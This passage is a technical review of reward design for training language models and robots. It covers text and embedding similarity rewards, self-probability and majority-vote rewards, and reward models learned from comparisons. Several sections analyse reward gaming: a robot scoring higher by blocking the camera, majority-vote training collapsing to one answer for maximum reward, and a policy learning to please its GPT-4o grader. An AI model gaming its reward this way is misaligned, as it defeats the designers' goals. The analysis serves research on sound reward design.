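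They also tried a reward model trained to tell correct patches from incorrect ones, which had the opposite effect. With it, the model resolved 171 issues but produced only 404 syntactically valid patches. With both rewards, it resolved 179.3. The similarity reward probably improves syntax because almost every developer's patch is valid code, so moving towards any of them helps. But whether a patch works can depend on details that barely change the text.

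The two studies used different models, data and training recipes, so their results don't show how much text similarity improves the repairs themselves. The improvement in syntax is easier to explain and much larger in Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

### Comparing the meaning of patches

If wording is a poor guide to what a patch does, a reward can compare meaning instead. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA did this in *Nemotron-Cascade*, using a language model's judgment rather than a distance between embeddings. Their reward is −1 for a patch that a program can't parse, 0 for one that leaves the code unchanged, and 1 for an exact match with the developer's patch. For any other patch, they ask the 72-billion-parameter model Kimi-Dev-72B whether the patch is semantically similar to the developer's, and the reward is the probability that the model assigns to "yes".

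Wang and colleagues compared it with text similarity by training a 14-billion-parameter model with each. They also tried setting every similarity below 0.5 to zero. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved, averaged over four runs.

| Similarity used in the reward | Correct files supplied | Four files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
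| Text | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text, with scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Meaning, as judged by the 72B model | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Meaning, with scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Judged similarity beat text similarity in each like-for-like comparison, but only by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Wang and colleagues also conclude that text similarity scores below 0.5 are an unreliable guide, because dropping them helped, while the judge's low scores still seemed useful. The evidence for this is weak, because the improvement was only 0.2 to 0.4 points, or one to two issues out of 500.

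The explanation is still plausible. Two patches to the same file can share names and surrounding lines even if one is useless, so small differences between low scores may mean little. GRPO enlarges these differences by dividing them by the group's standard deviation. If four bad patches score 0.18, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.22, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The best one gets a stronger push than a correct answer would in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers. With the cut-off, all four score 0, so the policy doesn't change.

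### BLEU as a reward for chat

Counting shared words may work better for chat answers than for patches, because a single character can decide whether a patch works, while the quality of a chat answer usually depends on many words. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' responses and vote for the better one. Other language models wrote reference answers, and the paper measured how often the response with the higher BLEU score against these references was also the one the user preferred.

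With five references per prompt, BLEU matched users' preferences 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer response. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%, and the paper gives both 75.6% and 77.6% for one with 27 billion. One prompt asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. Both responses had low BLEU scores, but the preferred one scored 0.18 and the other 0.10, partly because the preferred one shared the language headings and the figure 6.1 with the reference.

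Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. A strong model could also write poor references. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 4.5 times as long as the responses, and agreement fell to 69.5%, probably because the many unmatched words obscured the differences between the responses. BLEU did worst on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent expressions can look very different.

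Chang and colleagues then trained three models with BLEU as the reward. They used the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's BLEU score was lowest, from a pool of mostly writing tasks. The table gives average scores on four chat benchmarks, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
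| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO with the 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU came close to the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly beat it on Llama, and was up to 48 times faster to compute. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning matters just as much, because anyone with reference answers can train on them directly. BLEU beat fine-tuning on both Qwen models and lost to it on Llama. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote which. They rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the reward-model-trained one in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. On creative tasks, the two models scored almost the same (66.7 and 67.2), so imitating one reference didn't noticeably hurt creative writing on these tasks.

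### Checkable parts of a reference

BLEU gives an unimportant phrase as much credit as the fact the user asked for. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, address this by extracting what matters from the reference before training starts. Their method, RLVRR, has a language model list the key points that an answer must cover, then pick short keywords for each point from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of its text. The content reward averages the following score over the key points:

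score = length of LCS(K_z, K_y) / max(length of K_z, length of K_y)

K_z lists the keywords in the order they occur in the reference, and K_y lists the same keywords in the order they occur in the output. LCS is their longest common subsequence, the longest list of keywords that occurs in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. The language model also writes small Python checks of style, such as length and formatting, and gives each a weight. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores. Jiang and colleagues discard a training example if its reference scores below 0.7 on both.

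The denominator discourages padding. Suppose the reference contains keywords A, B and C once each. An output that mentions them once in that order scores 3/3, and one that repeats the sequence scores 3/6. When Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded the percentage of keywords present, the model wrote extremely long answers to include as many as possible. It averaged 17.8 on five open-ended benchmarks, compared with 31.1 for the full method.

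In the same experiments, BLEU performed much worse than Chang and colleagues found. On Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO with BLEU averaged 23.8, below supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 prompts (26.7) and GRPO with a reward model (28.8). BLEU was also behind both on Qwen2.5-7B. The two studies used different prompts, references, reward models and benchmarks. Chang and colleagues also reported that BLEU works best on prompts where the model starts with a low score, while Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random. BLEU may therefore need well-chosen training prompts, but neither study tested whether this explains the gap.

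Preparing the keywords and checks for RLVRR cost about $21 in model calls. Each training step took 0.7% longer with RLVRR than with random rewards, compared with 8.3% longer with the reward model.

### Comparing a picture with a described goal

A robot's goal may be specified only by a sentence. CLIP makes it possible to compute a reward directly from that sentence. It consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current camera image and the goal sentence.

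Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train a simulated humanoid robot in eight poses, each from a one-sentence description. One of the authors judged an attempt successful if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The robot succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at putting its hands on its hips, and failed every attempt at crossing its arms or standing on one leg.

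Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the other two poses look too much like ordinary standing for CLIP to distinguish them. For kneeling, the success rate rose from 36% with the simulator's original colours to 91% with more realistic ones, and to 100% when they also moved the camera. Of the four CLIP models they tried on this task, only the largest worked at all.

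Much of an image, such as the floor or the lighting, has nothing to do with the goal. To reduce its influence, Rocamonde and colleagues proposed *goal-baseline regularisation*, which adds a second sentence for the neutral state, such as "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let proj(s) be the point nearest to s on the line through b and g. The reward becomes

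R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

With α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine. With α = 1, only movement along the line from baseline to goal counts. That line may miss something relevant, so α is usually set between 0 and 1. For kneeling, this brought the reward closer to human labels, but it wasn't needed for the five successful poses.

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use the first image of the episode as the baseline:

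Φ = 0.7 · sim(current image, goal text) − 0.3 · sim(current image, first image)

The second term encourages the robot to leave its starting situation. Zhang and colleagues tested whether Φ rises as a task progresses, using frames from six successful episodes at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. Φ rose in 13 of the 18 steps from one frame to the next, or 72%. Guessing would get nine steps right on average and would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time. Φ also rose from the first frame to the last in all six episodes, but it put all four frames in the right order in only two. The best alternative, in which a model first described each image in words, got 12 steps right and took about two seconds per image, compared with five milliseconds for Φ.

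CLIP did best when the scene changed visibly, such as when a drawer opened. In one of the harder tasks, the robot had to insert a peg about seven pixels wide in the image. CLIP processes images in 32-by-32-pixel squares, so the whole peg fit inside one square.

Zhang and colleagues added Reward-Zero to a hand-written reward when training robots, and the robots learned faster and succeeded more often than with the hand-written reward alone. Because these tasks already had a reward, the result supports using Reward-Zero for shaping but doesn't show that it can replace a hand-written reward. Reward-Zero also lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it includes a bonus near the goal that is not a difference between potentials.

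### Why different failures can get the same score

A similarity reward is a single number that reflects how much the output differs from the standard, but not in what way. In the shop's program, `if total >= 101:` and `if total >= 900:` each differ from the developer's line by one character. Both score 0.94, so GRPO would give them the same advantage, even though the first denies the discount only to orders of exactly 100 euros and the second denies it to every order from 100 to 899.

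Embeddings have the same problem. Suppose the goal has the embedding (1, 0, 0) and two outputs have (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). Each has a cosine of 0.6 with the goal, so they get the same reward, even though their cosine with each other is only 0.36. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so outputs can differ from the goal in many more ways and still score the same. If the goal is to kneel, a robot that is halfway there could score the same as one that has fallen over.

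Reward-Zero's second term can favour the wrong kind of change, because it gives credit for any visible departure from the start. In an invented example, the starting image has a similarity of 0.25 to the goal text and 1 to itself, so Φ = −0.125. With the drawer a third open, the similarities might be 0.28 and 0.90, which gives Φ = −0.074. If the robot instead blocks the camera with its arm, they might be 0.25 and 0.80, which gives Φ = −0.065, a higher value than for opening the drawer.

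Adding the scores from separate checks into one reward hides which check an answer did poorly on. In RLVRR, an answer that scores 0.6 for content and 1 for style gets the same reward as one that scores 1 for content and 0.6 for style, even if the first omits the fact the user needed.

### When closer does mean better

The assumption holds when the policy's real mistakes move an output further from the standard than harmless variation does. Wrong facts and missing sections in a chat answer often do this, because they leave far fewer words that match the standard. A wrong boundary in a line of code or a wrong sign in an equation doesn't. Sometimes a designer can remove harmless variation before measuring similarity, for example by rewriting all comparisons in code in the same direction. The correct fix `if 100 <= total:` would then match the developer's line exactly.

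The standard also has to represent the range of acceptable outputs. One reference is enough if all good answers resemble it, as in a short factual reply. If good answers fall into distinct groups, the system needs a reference from each and should score an output against the nearest one. The references should be good answers of about the length the policy is likely to write. For a described goal, the difference between success and failure has to be visible in the image and large enough for the embedding model to detect. This was apparently not the case for the crossed arms or the peg.

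Even when these conditions hold at the start of training, they can fail later. Early on, a policy produces many malformed or irrelevant outputs, and similarity separates these from plausible ones quite well. Once nearly all outputs are plausible, the remaining differences in similarity more often reflect wording, so the reward needs another component that depends on whether the output works. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the reward model provided this component, and the combined reward led to about 39 more fixed issues than string matching alone.

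## Rewards from a model's own probabilities and agreement

A similarity reward uses a measure outside the policy to compare its output with a reference. A language model can also score its own work, because it assigns a probability to any text, including a reference answer it didn't write. If a piece of reasoning makes the reference more probable, the reasoning probably helped. Without a reference, a system can sample several attempts and measure how much they agree, or how confident the model is in them. These rewards need little or no outside scoring, so they suit many tasks that an answer checker can't handle. But they rely on what the model has already learned, so they can mislead training where the model is wrong.

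### Rewarding reasoning that makes the reference more probable

*VeriFree*, the method of Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, lets the policy write its reasoning z for a question x, then puts the reference answer y\* where the policy's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference at that point:

R = π(y\* | x, z) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

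Here pᵢ is the probability of the reference's i-th token (a word or part of a word), given everything before it.

If only one string counts as correct, this reward has the same average as an exact-match check. Suppose that after a given piece of reasoning the policy writes the correct string 30% of the time. The check returns 1 in 30% of samples and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two rewards give the same update on average and that VeriFree's update varies no more from sample to sample than the check's. The equivalence fails when several strings are correct. If the reference is 8/5, reasoning that makes the policy very likely to write "1.6" gets a low reward. This did little harm in their mathematics experiment, where adding equivalent correct answers to the training data improved results only slightly.

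VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference answer, weighted by the probability the policy gives that answer after its reasoning. Some earlier methods give this training full weight regardless of the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the reference answer is 6, they still train the model to write 6 next, which may teach it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives this case little weight because 6 is improbable after that reasoning.

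### Products, means and ranks

Multiplying probabilities makes the reward very sensitive to a single improbable token, such as a word the policy would have replaced with a synonym. Zhou and colleagues kept only references shorter than seven tokens. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the product with a mean. The first two rows below are from that paper and illustrate the difference. The third row is an added example.

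| Reasoning | Probabilities of the three reference tokens | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.537 |
| B | 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0315 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.05, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.317 |

A and B differ by only 0.04 on one token, but B's product is five times as large. The product also ranks C above A, although C makes the other two tokens much less probable. If GRPO compared these three attempts, A's advantage would be −0.87 with the product and +0.64 with the mean.

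The full RLPR reward subtracts a baseline:

R = clip(r − r₀, 0, 1), where r = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

The baseline r₀ is the same mean computed without any reasoning, so an attempt earns no reward just because the reference is easy to guess. GRPO would cancel r₀ because it is the same for every attempt at a question, so the subtraction can matter only through the clipping, which gives zero to any reasoning that makes the reference less probable. Removing this step lowered scores by 2.7 points on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and 2.4 on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems. Replacing the mean with a product lowered both scores by about 22 points.

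A mean has the opposite weakness, because a low probability on the one token that matters can lower it only slightly. Suppose a ten-token reference contains the word "not". If the policy assigns "not" a probability of 0.05 and the other nine tokens 0.9 each, the mean is 0.815, compared with 0.9 if "not" also had a probability of 0.9.

*NOVER* (2025) uses *perplexity*, which is low when the reference is probable, and then keeps only the ranking. For a reference of |g| tokens and reasoning of |t| tokens,

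P = exp(−Σ log pᵢ / (|g| · N)), where N = max(1, 1 + log |t|)

In a group of four attempts, the one with the lowest perplexity gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 as perplexity rises. For questions with an objectively correct answer, NOVER can instead give 1 to the best attempt and 0 to the rest. Ranking stops one extreme value from dominating the group, but it spaces the rewards equally even when the perplexities barely differ.

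### How well these rewards work

The table gives each method's main result. The models and benchmarks differ, so each row is comparable only with itself.

| Method | Model and test | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 67.2 | 65.9 with a trained verifier model |
| RLPR | Qwen2.5-7B, seven reasoning benchmarks | 40.9 | 53.6 | 52.0 with a trained verifier model |
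| NOVER | Qwen2.5-7B, seven varied datasets | 31.1 | 47.3 | 38.9 with supervised fine-tuning |

When Yu and colleagues reran VeriFree on Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 49.4, below the trained verifier. They also found that VeriFree was sensitive to the wording of the prompt template, and one template lowered its score by 8 points. RLPR also improved models from other families. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 35.6 to 42.3, compared with 38.5 for a rule-based answer check.

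Yu and colleagues also measured the reward's AUC, the chance that it scores a correct response above an incorrect one. People labelled eight responses to each of 50 mathematical and 50 general prompts. On the general prompts, a rule-based check reached an AUC of 0.61 and a trained verifier 0.69. The mean-probability reward beat the verifier on both kinds of prompt, even when a model with half a billion parameters computed it. But the responses came from a model that hadn't been trained to raise this reward, so the test doesn't show whether the ranking stays accurate after such training.

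*NOVER* reports that with only the perplexity ranking and a format reward, the policy's reasoning either grew into long, garbled text or shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the subject of the question. The formula may encourage the growth, because N rises with the length of the reasoning. If the reference tokens have an average log-probability of −1, P falls from 1.195 after 100 tokens of reasoning to 1.135 after 1,000, although the reference is no more probable. NOVER counters this with a bonus for attempts that have both lower perplexity and shorter reasoning than others. It also computes perplexity with a copy of the policy that it updates every 100 steps. With all its safeguards, training stayed stable for over 200,000 steps.

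Rewards based on the probability of a reference answer did poorly in two cases. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player makes a target number from four given numbers. A reward computed from the model's own scores for the expert answer left accuracy at 2.2%, against 2.0% before training, while GRPO with a text-similarity reward reached 45.1%. On the GSM8K school problems, the reward from the model's own scores did better, at 71.2% against 64.0%, so the better reward depends on the task. *NOVER* did worse than supervised fine-tuning, at 23.4% against 29.7%, on a dataset where some questions rest on a false premise. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy sometimes produces, and this policy rarely refused to answer, whereas fine-tuning could copy the refusals from the examples.

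### Majority vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *test-time reinforcement learning*, which works without reference answers. The policy answers a question 64 times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. Zuo and colleagues trained on the benchmark questions without using the known answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average over four benchmarks. The trained model's average attempt was also more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so training did more than teach the policy to imitate its first set of votes.

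The argument that agreement can stand in for correctness has four steps:

1. Correct attempts at a question end in the same answer.
2. Wrong attempts scatter, so the most common answer is usually right.
3. Rewarding the most common answer therefore makes correct answers more likely.
4. This stays true as training changes the policy.

When a problem has one short solution, correct attempts end in the same answer, but good essays don't share an answer, so a vote can't compare them.

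How much wrong answers scatter depends on the model and the question. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled Qwen2.5-3B 64 times on each of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. Very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but moderately common answers could be either. Multiple-choice questions leave wrong answers less room to scatter, which may be one reason Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

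Zuo and colleagues explain why training can work even when the vote is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. When the label is wrong, a wrong attempt still correctly receives 0 if it differs from the label, which they call a "lucky hit". The attempts varied so much that most did differ.

However, the accuracy of the rewards overstates the quality of the update. Suppose ten attempts contain the right answer once, one wrong answer twice, and seven different wrong answers once each. The vote picks the repeated wrong answer, but seven of the ten rewards are still correct because the seven other wrong answers get no reward. GRPO then gives the two attempts that match the vote an advantage of +2.0 and the other eight −0.5, so it reinforces only a wrong answer and discourages the right one. These lucky hits may limit the damage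 on such questions, but useful reinforcement has to come from questions where the vote is right.

### When the model is consistently wrong

Suppose a model makes the same mistake on a question 70% of the time and answers correctly 30% of the time. A vote among 64 attempts picks the mistake more than 99.9% of the time. In a group of ten with seven mistakes and three correct answers, each mistake has an advantage of +0.65 and each correct answer −1.53. Training therefore makes the mistake more likely, until the model always makes it. The average reward rises from 0.7 to 1, while accuracy falls from 30% to zero.

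*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that a majority reward drives the probability of the initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. Sampling more attempts doesn't help, because it only identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of the vote into chance variation from limited sampling and the bias of the majority itself. Its method makes smaller updates where the vote is unreliable, and it matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 settings. The method doesn't try to correct the majority's bias, which in general can't be identified without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check attempts, and this outside evidence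 can overturn a popular wrong answer before its share of the vote grows.

### Confidence rewards and collapse

A system can also reward confidence directly, for example by rewarding low *entropy*. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is high when the model spreads its probability over many options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about whether training should lower entropy. Supporters argue that a trained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and that its errors come mainly from uncertainty while writing. Critics reply that lowering entropy makes the policy settle too early. Entropy also doesn't measure correctness, so a model that gives one answer 90% probability and another 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits whichever answer is right.

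Confidence and agreement both become unreliable as rewards when training runs long. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) continued majority-vote training until the reward suddenly jumped while accuracy on held-out tests collapsed. A model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question, because its attempts then always agree. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found an earlier sign of trouble when training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. Agreement among attempts rose much faster with voted labels than with true ones, without a matching gain in accuracy.

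Collapse may also be hard to undo. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gradually changed a coefficient that controls exploration during majority-vote training on 64 multiple-choice questions. In one set of runs, a collapsed policy recovered only when the coefficient was 0.16 to 0.21 above the level at which the policy had collapsed. A designer who encourages exploration only after collapse therefore needs more of it than would have prevented the collapse.

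In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on certainty and majority voting across Qwen and Llama models and several subjects. Rewarding certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only the Qwen model with extra mathematical pre-training, on mathematics and science. A general Qwen model improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its attempts converged on a single output.

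### Merging attempts into a reference

*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends agreement to open-ended answers, where a vote is impossible. The policy writes eight responses, and a frozen copy of the starting model merges them into one improved response, the *pseudo-reference*. On questions with a checkable answer, a response earns 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-reference. On open-ended questions, the frozen model turns the pseudo-reference into at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as "recommends consulting a medical professional". GPT-4o then judges each response against the criteria, and the reward is the share that the response meets.

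Merging attempts can produce a correct answer that a majority vote would miss. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B's merged answer differed from the majority answer on 4.8% of problems and was right in 86% of those cases. On about 1% of problems, it was right even though all eight attempts were wrong. Merging eight attempts reached 85% accuracy, while rewriting a single attempt reached 80%, so the benefit came not only from having one more try.

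Jayalath and colleagues tested the self-proposed criteria on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote grading criteria. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and scored them on 500 held-out conversations. Training with self-proposed criteria worked about as well as training with the physicians' criteria on two of the three models. On all three, it worked better than training with a judge that was asked directly whether a response matched the pseudo-reference. If anything, the comparison favours the physicians' criteria, because physicians also wrote the criteria used in the final test.

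However, GPT-4o graded both the training responses and the final test, so part of the gain could come from the policy learning to write what GPT-4o accepts. The method needs no human reference answers, but it does need an outside scorer for open-ended tasks. If all eight responses contain the same bad medical advice, the merged response will probably contain it too, and the frozen model may turn it into a criterion. Training gains levelled off once the eight responses became similar, because little disagreement was left to resolve.

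### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve after training even if the reward was uninformative. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the true answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the difference between Qwen and Llama, and found that even rewards based on incorrect majority answers helped the Qwen model.

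*Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations. One involves *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change each token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while one at 0.85 can rise to 1. Random updates may therefore strengthen habits that are already common, and Qwen's habit of reasoning in a code-like style suits these problems. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

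The remaining explanation is the strength of the starting model. Supporters of this explanation calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter and find gains in models outside the Qwen family as well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues that its training data didn't overlap with Qwen's, so contamination may not explain every case.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on meaningless strings of tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. Results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Apparently the instruction draws out behaviour that the model already has, and some random updates then strengthen it.

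These findings weaken part of the evidence for majority voting. Zuo and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but random rewards also gave large gains with that model and benchmark. Their increase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 48.6% to 63.7%, is better evidence, since random rewards did little for Llama. Rahman and colleagues found no such benefit for Llama, but they tested their models on questions that weren't used in training. Majority voting may improve Llama's answers to the questions it trains on without improving its reasoning on others.

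As of October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute over random rewards as unresolved. Rahman and colleagues come closest to saying when self-generated rewards bring real gains. They found that the models that improved already wrote reasoning that supported their answers, while those that failed often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them. Majority voting began to help a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after they trained it on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. Further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematics made the gains larger. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't make majority voting work, even after the extra pre-training.

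Rahman and colleagues recommend stopping when the training reward has levelled off and test performance stays flat. To apply that rule, a designer needs at least a few questions with known answers, because the model's agreement with itself can keep rising whether or not its test performance improves.

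## Reward models learned from comparisons and demonstrations

Correcting a model's consistent mistakes requires information from outside the model. People who can't write a scoring rule can often pick the better of two outputs or produce a good one, and a reward model can learn from these comparisons or demonstrations.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The *Bradley–Terry model* connects scores with choices. Each output has a score r, and the model assumes that someone who compares A with B picks A with probability

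P(A ≻ B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

How often A wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. A wins half the time when the scores are equal, 73% of the time when its score is 1 higher, and 95% of the time when its score is 3 higher.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of all the choices together is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into a loss to minimise. If p is the probability that the model gives to the choice the labeller actually made, that comparison adds

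L = −log p

Each update widens the gap between the winner's and loser's scores in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the observed choice, so the least likely choices change the scores most.

In practice a neural network computes r, but a reward with two weights is enough to show an update. Suppose r = a · (correct facts) + b · (length in hundreds of words), and both weights start at zero. A user prefers a 100-word reply with two correct facts to a 300-word reply with one. The model gives this choice p = 0.5, so L = 0.69. The update changes each weight by the step size, times 1 − p, times the difference between winner and loser in that feature. With a step size of 0.2:

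- a = 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.1
- b = 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −0.2

The replies now score 0 and −0.5, p rises to 0.62 and L falls to 0.47.

The weight on length moved twice as far as the weight on facts, although the user may not have cared about length at all. One comparison can't show which of the differences mattered. Correcting the error requires comparisons in which the reply with more facts is also the longer one.

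### Comparisons without human labellers

Human choices are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have replaced the labeller with a model. In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov and colleagues had a language model choose between captions of events in the game NetHack, then trained a reward function on its choices. RL-VLM-F (2024) used one call to a vision-language model to analyse a pair of camera images of a robot, and a second call to pick the image closer to the goal. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports that this method worked better on every task tested than asking the model for a score directly or using CLIP similarity.

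Katkuri and colleagues get more from each call by having GPT-5.6 Luna rank three to five images at once. They train the reward with the *Plackett–Luce model*, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the images, then the best of those that remain. For three images,

P(A ≻ B ≻ C) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)) × exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + exp(r_C))

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. For two images, it reduces to Bradley–Terry. The best ranking-based reward gave a mean success rate of 86%. In each of three simulated robot-arm tasks, at least one ranking size matched or beat the pairwise methods. This comparison somewhat favours ranking, because it uses the best of three ranking sizes for each task but only one result for each pairwise method.

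Models used as labellers make mistakes, and the Bradley–Terry loss is sensitive to them. If the reward model gives the labelled choice a probability p of 0.01, the update has 99% of its maximum strength, whether the reward model or the label is wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* describes mean absolute error, 1 − p, as better suited to noisy labels. Its slope is p(1 − p), or about 0.01 here, so the suspicious label has almost no effect, but the reward model also learns slowly when such a label is right. A labeller can also abstain, and *SPEAR* (2026) studies how to choose questions when each answer costs money and some questions go unanswered.

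Some pairs of videos need no labels, because the way they are built determines which one is better. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to train a general reward model for robots on over a million recordings. It paired an expert's attempt with a failed one, a video of the requested task with a video of a different task, and a normal video with a copy that partly runs backwards. Robots trained with Robometer's help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative, depending on the application.

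Specialised training seems necessary for now. *RoboReward* (Lee and Wagenmaker, 2026) found that no vision-language model it tested did well across all robot tasks. Its own 8-billion-parameter model gave better results on a real robot than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but worse results than rewards from people. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds that large reward models take a lot of compute to run in fast simulators and are hard to correct when they are wrong.

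### Inverse reinforcement learning

Demonstrations show good behaviour but don't include anything worse to compare it with. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is close to the best possible. This condition alone is too weak, because a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good. The learner's own attempts can serve as the missing comparison:

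max over R, min over π: E_expert[R(y)] − E_π[R(y)]

The two terms are the average rewards of the expert's outputs and the policy's outputs. Training alternates between changing the reward R to widen the gap between them and training the policy π on the new reward, which narrows the gap again. When the policy's outputs match the expert's, the terms cancel and the reward stops changing.

In the *adversarial* form, the reward comes from a classifier that estimates the probability D that an output is the expert's:

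R = log D − log(1 − D)

An output with D = 0.8 gets a reward of 1.39, one with D = 0.5 gets 0, and one with D = 0.2 gets −1.39. The learner therefore gets more reward when the classifier mistakes its outputs for the expert's.

The classifier may learn to recognise the expert by irrelevant features. If the expert always writes short sentences, the classifier can identify it by sentence length alone, and the policy learns the expert's style instead of its reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by changing the classifier's training examples. The positive examples include the policy's own reasoning when it reaches the expert's final answer, and the negative examples include expert reasoning with planted errors, so both groups contain both styles.

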